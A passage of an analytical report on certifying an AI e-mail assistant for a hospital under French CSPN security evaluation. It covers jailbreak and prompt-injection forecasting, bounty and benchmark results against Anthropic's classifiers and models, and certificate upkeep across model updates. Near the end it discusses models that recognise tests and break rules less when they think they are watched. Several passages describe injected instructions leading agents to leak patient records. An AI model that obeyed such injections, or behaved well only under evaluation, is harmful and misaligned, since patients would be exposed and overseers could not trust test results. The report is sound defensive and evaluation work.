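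Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases.

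Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. A popular assistant may receive billions of queries, and nobody has checked whether the forecasts hold at that scale. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may.

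Later results are mixed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts labelled as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to only 2,050 gave a forecast that was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

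One cause they identify is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an unusual, risky kind, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 later prompts will contain about ten. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A better way of drawing the line would not help if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the unusual ones. The queries that Jones and colleagues used came from a model following set instructions, so they may have been more uniform than real users' prompts, which could explain why underestimates were less common with those queries.

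Schwarzer and Niekum propose to fix this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Changing the product to suit the test is an odd idea for a certifier, but ANSSI already fails products that are too messy to examine in the time available.

Angell and colleagues are more optimistic about forecasting. They report that their measurements on a set of test queries accurately predict both average and worst-case harm on queries outside the set. They also alter the model's internal calculations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct mathematically for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and about 500 were enough to measure a probability of one in 10,000. A laboratory would need access to the model's internals to do the same, and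 the assistant's vendor may not have that access either.

### What the laboratory can claim

A hospital can still learn something from skilled evaluators who adapted their attacks and failed, even though no formula turns their failures into a rate. How much it learns depends on two other probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability, before the test, that an easy attack exists, and $d$ the probability that the laboratory would find one if it does. After a null result, the probability that an easy attack exists is

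$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}$$

With $q=50\%$ and $d=80\%$, this comes to 17%, so the test was well worth paying for. With $q=95\%$ and the same $d$, it comes to 79%. For a firewall from a careful manufacturer, $q$ may be 50% or lower. For a language model that reads strangers' mail, it is probably much higher, since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. After the same 25 days of failed attacks, the hospital would then be fairly confident in the firewall but still suspicious of the assistant.

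Both numbers are guesses here, but ANSSI could estimate $d$ by giving the laboratory versions of an assistant with planted weaknesses and counting how many it finds in the allotted time. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so the count would probably overstate the laboratory's ability to find natural ones.

The laboratory can defend a claim about its own search without knowing $q$ or $d$. It could report that a named program generated 3,000 messages and none extracted the planted file, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 messages from that program would extract it. It could add that two evaluators with access to the model's parameters spent ten days on listed methods and found no complete attack scoring 13 points or fewer. Neither statement covers an attacker who uses a different method.

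ANSSI's criteria come close to this wording, since they describe a pass in terms of what the laboratory could not exploit. For a learned component, 25 days without a successful attack can support that description, but not the broader promise of resistance in ANSSI's brochure for users.

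## What happened when the same defences met small and large attack budgets

In the published comparisons, the searchers, the prizes or the AI system usually changed along with the budget, so a longer search may have found more for reasons other than its length. To measure what a short test misses, someone could instead give the same system to two equally skilled teams, stop the first after 25 days and let the second continue for a year.

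### Image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers met the problem first. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), they used to publish defences that suited a narrow context, and others broke most of them by slightly modifying known attacks. Developers then began to design adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from three leading machine learning conferences. The developers had tried to test these defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen.

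The short test was the developers' own evaluation, and every defence passed it. But time may not have been the main difference. Carlini already had a reputation for brief rebuttals of published defences, and he and his colleagues had no stake in the defences surviving. An independent laboratory with equally good staff might have broken many of them within a few weeks. It would have needed to study each defence separately, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

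Other researchers still wanted a standard test that anyone could run. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the model's internals. In a large study of defences, it found failures that the original evaluations had missed in almost every case. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, uses AutoAttack to rank them and had evaluated more than 120 models by 2021. Because developers might tune new defences to AutoAttack, the leaderboard's organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its result may overstate a model's robustness. A certifier could copy this arrangement by giving every product the same short test and running an open-ended search only when the results look suspicious.

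According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, adversarial training is one of the few defences that kept any advantage under adaptive attack, although it still performs poorly.

### Two searches of similar size

The best series of comparisons for language models concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss.

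Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page announcing the results, reports 183 active participants over two months. None succeeded. At a stricter threshold of about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, nobody got more than six answers.

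Anthropic cautiously describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues' mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At eight hours a day, the mean is 590 person-days, almost ten times ANSSI's largest evaluation. A 25-day test by the same people would also have ended in a pass.

One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the software around the classifier that let participants receive up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count it as a failure of the classifier, but a CSPN evaluator would have had to count it against the product, because the attacker gets the forbidden text either way. Conventional security laboratories are good at finding this sort of flaw.

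The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version. It first tested this version on a fixed set of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that worked on the underlying model from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened a demo of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total.

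Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two participants used several different jailbreaks. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Jan Leike announced on 9 February that somebody had passed every level but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic confirmed that someone had.

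If the participants spread their work evenly over the week, they put in 25 person-days in the first nine hours and 60 in less than a day. A test of either length would almost certainly have ended in a pass. But a team of two found the universal jailbreak in at most the week the demo lasted, while hundreds of other people looked for a week without finding it. On ANSSI's table, a week of work by several experts scores 9 points, which is within reach of a "basic" attacker. ANSSI does not evaluate refusals, but if it did, this system would probably have passed the test despite failing the criterion.

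The two searches were similar in size but had opposite results, so budget can't explain the difference. The demo tested a more lenient version of the defence on a single topic. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer counted, and on the third day Anthropic announced prizes of up to $20,000. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, whereas in normal operation it could have updated them and investigated suspicious users.

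### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on the original design and three successors. It classes a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it extracts answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the table below, a universal jailbreak extracts answers with that level of detail to all eight.

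| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that sees both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| First check based on the model's internal calculations | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows a newer implementation of the design whose prototype had survived the two-month bounty, this time guarding a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The people who found its four universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, so one person with the right idea could have broken it in under four working days. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, apparently the one from the public demo.

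The zero in the third row wrongly suggests that the system had no universal jailbreaks. The bounty hunters found none in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest case in the series of a large search missing something important.

The system in the last row guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but it also rests on the fewest attempts, 198,000. At the first design's discovery rates, that many attempts would have produced an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and none about a third of the time. They would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and one or fewer about 12% of the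 time. These estimates assume that discoveries occur independently and at a steady rate. The newest system is probably better than the first, but the bounty alone is weaker evidence of this than the table suggests.

Under the same assumption, at a rate of one high-risk jailbreak per 1,736 hours, a laboratory searching for 200 hours would have roughly an 11% chance of finding one. Trained evaluators should find them faster than the average bounty hunter, but they would need to be many times faster for a pass to be much evidence of security.

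Conditions also changed between these bounties. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, gave participants free access, and showed them earlier questions with the marking criteria. Most of these changes should have helped attackers, which makes the later systems' improvement more credible. The models behind the classifiers also changed, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

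### Success by number of attempts

Automated tests of prompt injection control the attack budget better because a program can make the same number of attempts against every model. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

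If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual success rate is much lower, so some targets must be far harder to break than others, and repeating an attack on the hard ones gains little. This counts in favour of short tests, because the first ten attempts uncovered more than half of what 100 attempts did.

VentureBeat reports an even wider range for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards. A laboratory that tested only coding would have called the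 model robust, and making more attempts in the same test would not have corrected that conclusion.

More recent figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios, in which injected instructions try to make a model do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks were chosen because they worked well across several models.

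| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The models rank in the same order at both budgets, but the choice of budget could change which ones pass certification. If a certifier allowed an attack success rate of up to 5%, all three would pass when attackers get one attempt, but only Opus 5 would pass when they get fifteen. Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

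In other tests in the same system card, the ranking depends on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. With Anthropic's injection detectors on, 0.09% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 in coding environments succeeded, half the 0.18% rate for Opus 5, but attackers broke 5 of 40 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and 4 of 40 for Opus 5. For Opus 4.8 in computer-use tests, turning on the detectors lowered the success rate from 7.14% to 5.11% of attempts but raised the number of broken scenarios from 7 to 8 out of 14. A difference of one scenario may be due to chance. The count of broken scenarios is still more useful to the hospital, since an attacker needs only one success.

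A low success rate per attempt can therefore look more reassuring than it should. Without detectors, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 0.56% of coding attempts, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. However, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker usually can't do, and 200 attempts might attract attention in the real world.

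The coding test may also make Opus 5, the newest model, look more robust than it is. The attacking program was trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. If those earlier models included Opus 4.8, the attacks suited Opus 4.8 better than Opus 5. Human attackers had not yet tested Opus 5 in the live bug bounty, which Anthropic was still setting up when it published the card.

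Buyers can rarely make this comparison for other developers' models. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic reported results for increasing numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection evaluation for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks and cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences.

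### Public competitions on agents

Many of the attacks in these benchmarks come from competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public challenge on Gray Swan's online platform, in which participants competed for cash prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. In one successful attack, an assistant looked up another patient's medical records and disclosed them, which is very close to what our hospital fears. The organisers continually add participants' attacks to public benchmarks, so a developer can test a system against many people's attacks in an afternoon.

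Such a test becomes less informative as models approach its maximum score. Anthropic stopped reporting results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark in 2026 because its models had been at or near the maximum for several releases. Those scores can't show whether the models had become much more robust in general or had become good at resisting that particular collection of attacks. The replacement, which builds on a later Gray Swan competition, separated the models again. Gray Swan, Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes for testing AI built it together. A laboratory that kept using the old benchmark would have passed every recent Claude model and learned almost nothing about how they differ.

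A smaller contest shows how much the result depends on who is searching for attacks. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed ten days of competition in September 2025, with 11 challenges and 217 active players. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final scenario, which had several layers of defence. Success rates were about 83% for manipulating a model's output and about 75% for extracting protected data.

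If a certifier had picked one of these players at random to test the final scenario for ten days, the system would have passed about two times out of three. With two players working separately over the same ten days, the chance of a pass falls to 44%, and with five it falls to about 13%. A laboratory would choose better evaluators than randomly chosen entrants, but the products it tests, unlike contest puzzles, are not designed to be solvable. For a given number of person-days, a laboratory may do better to have several people attack separately for a short time than one person for a long time.

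### When a short test was enough

Short tests have often exposed serious weaknesses. AISI's experts jailbroke one leading system in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. In Anthropic's tests of models that use a web browser, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. With the models set to reason before answering and no additional safeguards, attackers broke 81 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 71 for Claude Mythos 5. These results are enough to conclude that both models are unsafe in a browser without protection. A longer search would not invalidate the failures already found, provided that the product stays the same.

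The same test produced some of the best results for any defence in this area. Anthropic's strongest safeguards combine detectors that inspect incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With these safeguards in place, attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios for Opus 5, none for Mythos 5 and one for Opus 4.8. An attack has to defeat both layers, and the classifier limits what the model can do even after an injection has worked, much as containment does.

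Ten attempts per scenario is a small budget, though, and the coding results suggest what it could miss. With the detectors on, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of 8,000 attempts, or about 14 times, all in 4 of the 40 scenarios. With only ten attempts per scenario, the expected number of successes would have been about 0.7, so roughly half of such tests would have found none.

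## Whether a result still holds after deployment and updates

A CSPN laboratory tests one version of a product in one configuration. The vendor may have changed either by the time a hospital reads the certificate. ANSSI's rules for such changes suit a firewall whose maker can list what changed in an update, but they suit a language model much less well.

### The rules for new versions and new flaws

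A CSPN certificate lasts three years, a limit that ANSSI added to its procedure only in March 2022. New versions are not covered automatically, but the vendor can ask ANSSI to extend its confidence to one of them. ANSSI's *Maintien de la confiance* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Within 24 months of certification, the vendor lists every technical change since the certified version, including changes made in uncertified releases in between.
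2. The vendor rates the potential effect on the evaluated security functions as minor or major.
3. The laboratory that did the original evaluation may give an opinion, based only on the vendor's report.
4. ANSSI confirms or rejects the rating. If the changes are minor, it issues a maintenance report.

Maintenance does not require anyone to attack the new version. The maintenance report attests that, on the day ANSSI certified the old version, the new one would have been just as resistant. It also warns that nobody has analysed the new version against attacks that have appeared since. For major changes, an earlier edition of ANSSI's *Maintien de la confiance* (2022) requires a new application, though the laboratory reuses as many of its old results as it can.

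ANSSI can suspend a certificate if someone finds a vulnerability or if the vendor gave the evaluators inaccurate information. The vendor then has a month to propose a remedy. If ANSSI considers the plan suitable, the vendor gets up to three more months to carry it out and prove that it has solved the problem permanently, for example with the results of a re-evaluation. ANSSI then takes up to a month to decide whether to lift the suspension or withdraw the certificate. During the suspension, the vendor must stop advertising the certificate, but customers can keep using the product.

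German certificates are valid for a shorter time. BSI (2025), the certification report for a LANCOM network gateway, limits the certificate to two years because attack methods develop over time.

### A new model every two months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. A standard CSPN evaluation takes eight weeks. If a laboratory had started evaluating an e-mail assistant built on Opus 5 the day the model came out, it would have finished four days before the release of Opus 5.5, and ANSSI would still have had to review the report. At that pace, Opus 5 would have about 18 successors before the certificate expired. The assistant's vendor could skip most of them, but not all, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models.

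Conventional products have a milder form of this problem. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed organisations and identified seven barriers to adopting the Common Criteria, including slowness and outdated results. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how, when the maker of a certified product issues a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version behind or keep the certified version and its known flaw. When software changes weekly or daily, customers face this choice constantly, and the evaluated version is long out of date by the time a months-long evaluation ends. CSPN's eight-week evaluation shortens this delay but does not remove it.

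Patel, who used to test products at a Common Criteria laboratory in the United States, expects learned components to put more strain on this kind of testing. The prescribed tests check items on a list one at a time, such as the encryption methods a product claims to support, but a learned component's behaviour isn't a list of separate items. The component's version changes whenever its parameters do, and testers discover its typical failures rather than finding them in a specification. Patel thinks it is unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state. This part of the argument is based on how the scheme works rather than on experience of testing AI, since Patel worked at the laboratory from 2019 to 2021, mostly on cryptography.

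ANSSI's continuity procedure depends on a similar assumption, that the vendor can say what an update affects. A programmer who has changed the login page can argue that the encryption still works as before. A vendor that replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 can't argue the same about how the assistant treats strangers' instructions, because any of the model's behaviour may have changed. An honest vendor would therefore rate every model replacement "major". If the security target assumed a compromised model, however, the vendor could reasonably rate the replacement "minor". The certified functions would be ordinary code that must work whatever the model produces, so a certificate based on containment could remain valid through several model replacements.

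### Changes without a new version number

The assistant's behaviour also depends on things that vendors and customers change without releasing a new version:

- The vendor can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every task. A new sentence asking it to be more accommodating to patients could make it more willing to obey a stranger who claims to be one.
- The hospital can connect another tool. Once the assistant can search the patient database, an injected instruction that used to produce an odd draft may retrieve a medical record.
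- Staff can add documents to the folder from which the assistant retrieves information. Anyone who can write to the folder can then try to instruct the model.
- The vendor can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples from a particular field.
- Either party may be able to shorten or switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning, to save time and money.

On a strict reading of the certificate, some of these changes take the assistant out of its certified configuration, but the hospital gets no warning when that happens. Patel observes the same of firewalls and routers, whose administrators leave the tested configuration through a series of sensible decisions.

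A supplier can update a hosted model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Kaplan's own study measured how fine-tuning affects tested behaviour. When up to three-quarters of the medical advice used for training was subtly harmful, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still answered like a model trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A laboratory that tested only the default setting would have missed this change, which would first have appeared when a customer turned reasoning off. Kaplan caused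 the change on purpose and used small models, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

### Repairing a learned flaw in four months

Suppose a researcher publishes a message that makes the certified assistant forward patients' files, and ANSSI suspends the certificate. The vendor could correct a faulty line of code, but if the model learned the flaw, there may be no equivalent line to correct.

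The deadlines are also tight. A vendor that rents its model can't retrain it and has to wait for the supplier. If ANSSI wants a standard re-evaluation as proof, the laboratory needs eight of the roughly thirteen weeks allowed for the remedy, which leaves about five weeks to produce a better model and adapt the assistant to it. The laboratory would then have to show that the problem was gone for good, but it could report only that certain attacks no longer worked.

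A vendor in this position would do better to change the ordinary code. It could block the published message within hours, though that wouldn't stop a reworded version. It could also prevent the assistant from sending attachments to outside addresses, which a laboratory could check in a few days. Customers would lose a function they may have paid for, but ANSSI could verify the repair.

### Models that recognise tests

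A clean result may be a poor guide to the assistant's behaviour in the hospital even if nobody changes anything, because some models can tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The models were less likely to break rules covertly when they thought they were being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the frequency of such remarks rising from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

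By 2026, signs that models could recognise tests had started to affect official assessments. Kaplan cites an Anthropic document from that year in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings from 2025 and 2026 that altering a model's internal signals of test recognition changes its behaviour in ways that matter for safety.

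Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. When one record of each kind is picked at random, the models rate the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of the three big developers in the study outperformed its predecessors.

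This experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked. It doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted during a task such as sorting mail, or that they act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguish test prompts from real ones in their internal calculations, but this doesn't show an effect on behaviour either. Some evidence suggests that recognition has little effect. Knecht and colleagues, whom Kaplan cites, found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say that they are in a test. In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests produced similar results to the rest. The evidence that models can recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that recognition usually changes what they do.

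Where it does change behaviour, clean trials are worth less. Suppose the assistant recognises a share $r$ of the laboratory's trials and never fails in those. In the other trials, as in real use, it fails with probability $p$. After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is no longer $3/n$ but

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1% if the assistant recognises none of them, 0.5% if it recognises 80%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. The laboratory doesn't know the fraction recognised, $r$, so it can't correct the bound.

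Recognizing a test can also make a product look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognizes that nothing real is at stake. A vendor whose assistant leaked a planted file could argue that the assistant had detected that the patient was invented. ANSSI would have good reason to ignore this argument, since no one could check it.

Evaluators have several ways to reduce the problem:

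- They can make tests more realistic, for instance by giving the assistant a mailbox full of believable correspondence. Li and colleagues released their method so that evaluators can find out which tests are easiest to recognise. The comparison needs care, because models judge a record partly by the style of whichever model wrote it.
- They can read the model's reasoning for remarks about tests. This catches only some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time.
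- They can suppress the recognition inside the model. Hua and colleagues, according to Kaplan, trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal calculations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A laboratory testing an assistant with a rented model would rarely have the access to do this.

All of this takes time from a 25-day budget. Tests of the ordinary code around the model don't have the problem, because a rule that blocks outside addresses works the same way in the laboratory and in the hospital.

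### Shorter validity and retesting

The simplest way to keep certificates current is to let them expire sooner, though some schemes set no expiry date. PSA Certified's *Certificate Validity* says that the scheme's certificates never expire but that confidence in them diminishes with time, and it recommends that holders consider renewal every year. For CSPN, yearly certification would take 75 person-days over three years instead of 25. If each certificate lasted only until the next model, which is 60 days at the recent pace, certification would take about 450 person-days over the same period. The laboratory would then be testing almost continuously, and the vendor could still edit the system prompt the day after each test.

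Retesting after each change deals with that more directly. The EU's Common Criteria scheme, in the text that Lexaris reproduces, also provides for a re-assessment when the threats have changed but the product has not. The original laboratory reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. CSPN's maintenance report leaves out this analysis. An AI product needs both kinds of retest because its parts and the attacks on it change at the same time.

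Much of the retesting could be automated. A laboratory could keep every attack it has tried and run them all overnight whenever the vendor changes something. It would have to keep adding new attacks, and to allow for chance when comparing results. Kaplan asks whether a rise in the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.9% is a real change. With 1,000 independent replies before the change and 1,000 after, the failures would rise from 4 to 9, and two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about one time in five. With 10,000 replies each, they would rise from 40 to 90, which is very unlikely to be chance.

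Retesting on change works only if somebody notices the change. Patel recommends giving every certified device a command that reports whether it is still in its evaluated configuration. For the e-mail assistant, the command could list the exact model, the system prompt, the connected tools and the reasoning setting, and the hospital could compare the list with the certificate. Patel concedes that this only shows that the configuration has changed and does not update the certificate. The command would also miss a model that the supplier had updated without changing its name, unless the supplier cooperated.

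### Certifying a process or a period

BSI wants to move part of the assessment from the product to the way its maker develops it. ICCC's *Certification Strategy of the Federal Office for Information Security* (2026), the summary of a BSI talk scheduled for 29 September, describes the final goal as software updates that involve neither a laboratory nor a certification body, provided there is enough assurance in the development process. According to Fiscal Requirements' *BSI enables faster software updates without recertification*, BSI is introducing a procedure of this kind. It certifies a manufacturer's development process for three years, with yearly audits, and certified products keep their status through updates.

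For ordinary software, a sound process is decent evidence of a sound update, because reviewers can read the changed code and test what it affects. An auditor could likewise check that the assistant's vendor repeated its attack tests before every release and recorded every edit to the system prompt. But nobody has a training process that reliably preserves a model's resistance to attack, so the vendor could follow its procedures perfectly and still release a more vulnerable assistant. The laboratory would therefore also have to test a sample of the releases. Patel mentions combining process audits with sample testing as a possibility, but knows of no workable version for Common Criteria.

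An auditor could also attest to a period instead of a single date. For example, the auditor might state that from January to June the vendor tested each release, kept within its approved configurations and answered every report of a flaw on time. An audit framework such as BSI's A5 would suit this kind of statement. The hospital would learn about the months in which it used the assistant, but only afterwards, and it would learn more about the vendor's conduct than about the product's resistance to attack. Vendors may not want such supervision. ANSSI removed ongoing surveillance from CSPN in 2021 because nobody used it, and applicants preferred re-evaluation.

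### Monitoring and duties to report

Some of the necessary duties already exist. The German certificate for the LANCOM gateway requires its holder to maintain a contact address for vulnerability reports, investigate each report promptly, tell BSI about any flaw found after certification, and give users a free fix. The Cyber Resilience Act extends similar duties to uncertified products. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT criticises draft CRA implementing legislation* notes that manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents since 11 September 2026.

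Unlike a laboratory test, monitoring the assistant in the hospital records how the model behaves with real mail, real tools and the current system prompt. It also largely avoids the problem of the model recognizing that it is being tested. However, patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and the vendor, which has the duty to report, may not be allowed to read the hospital's mail.

A reporting duty also depends on someone noticing the failure. If the assistant sends a file to a stranger, an administrator can find the message in the mail server's records. If the assistant leaves a patient's drug allergy out of a summary, the hospital may find out only when the patient reacts to the drug.
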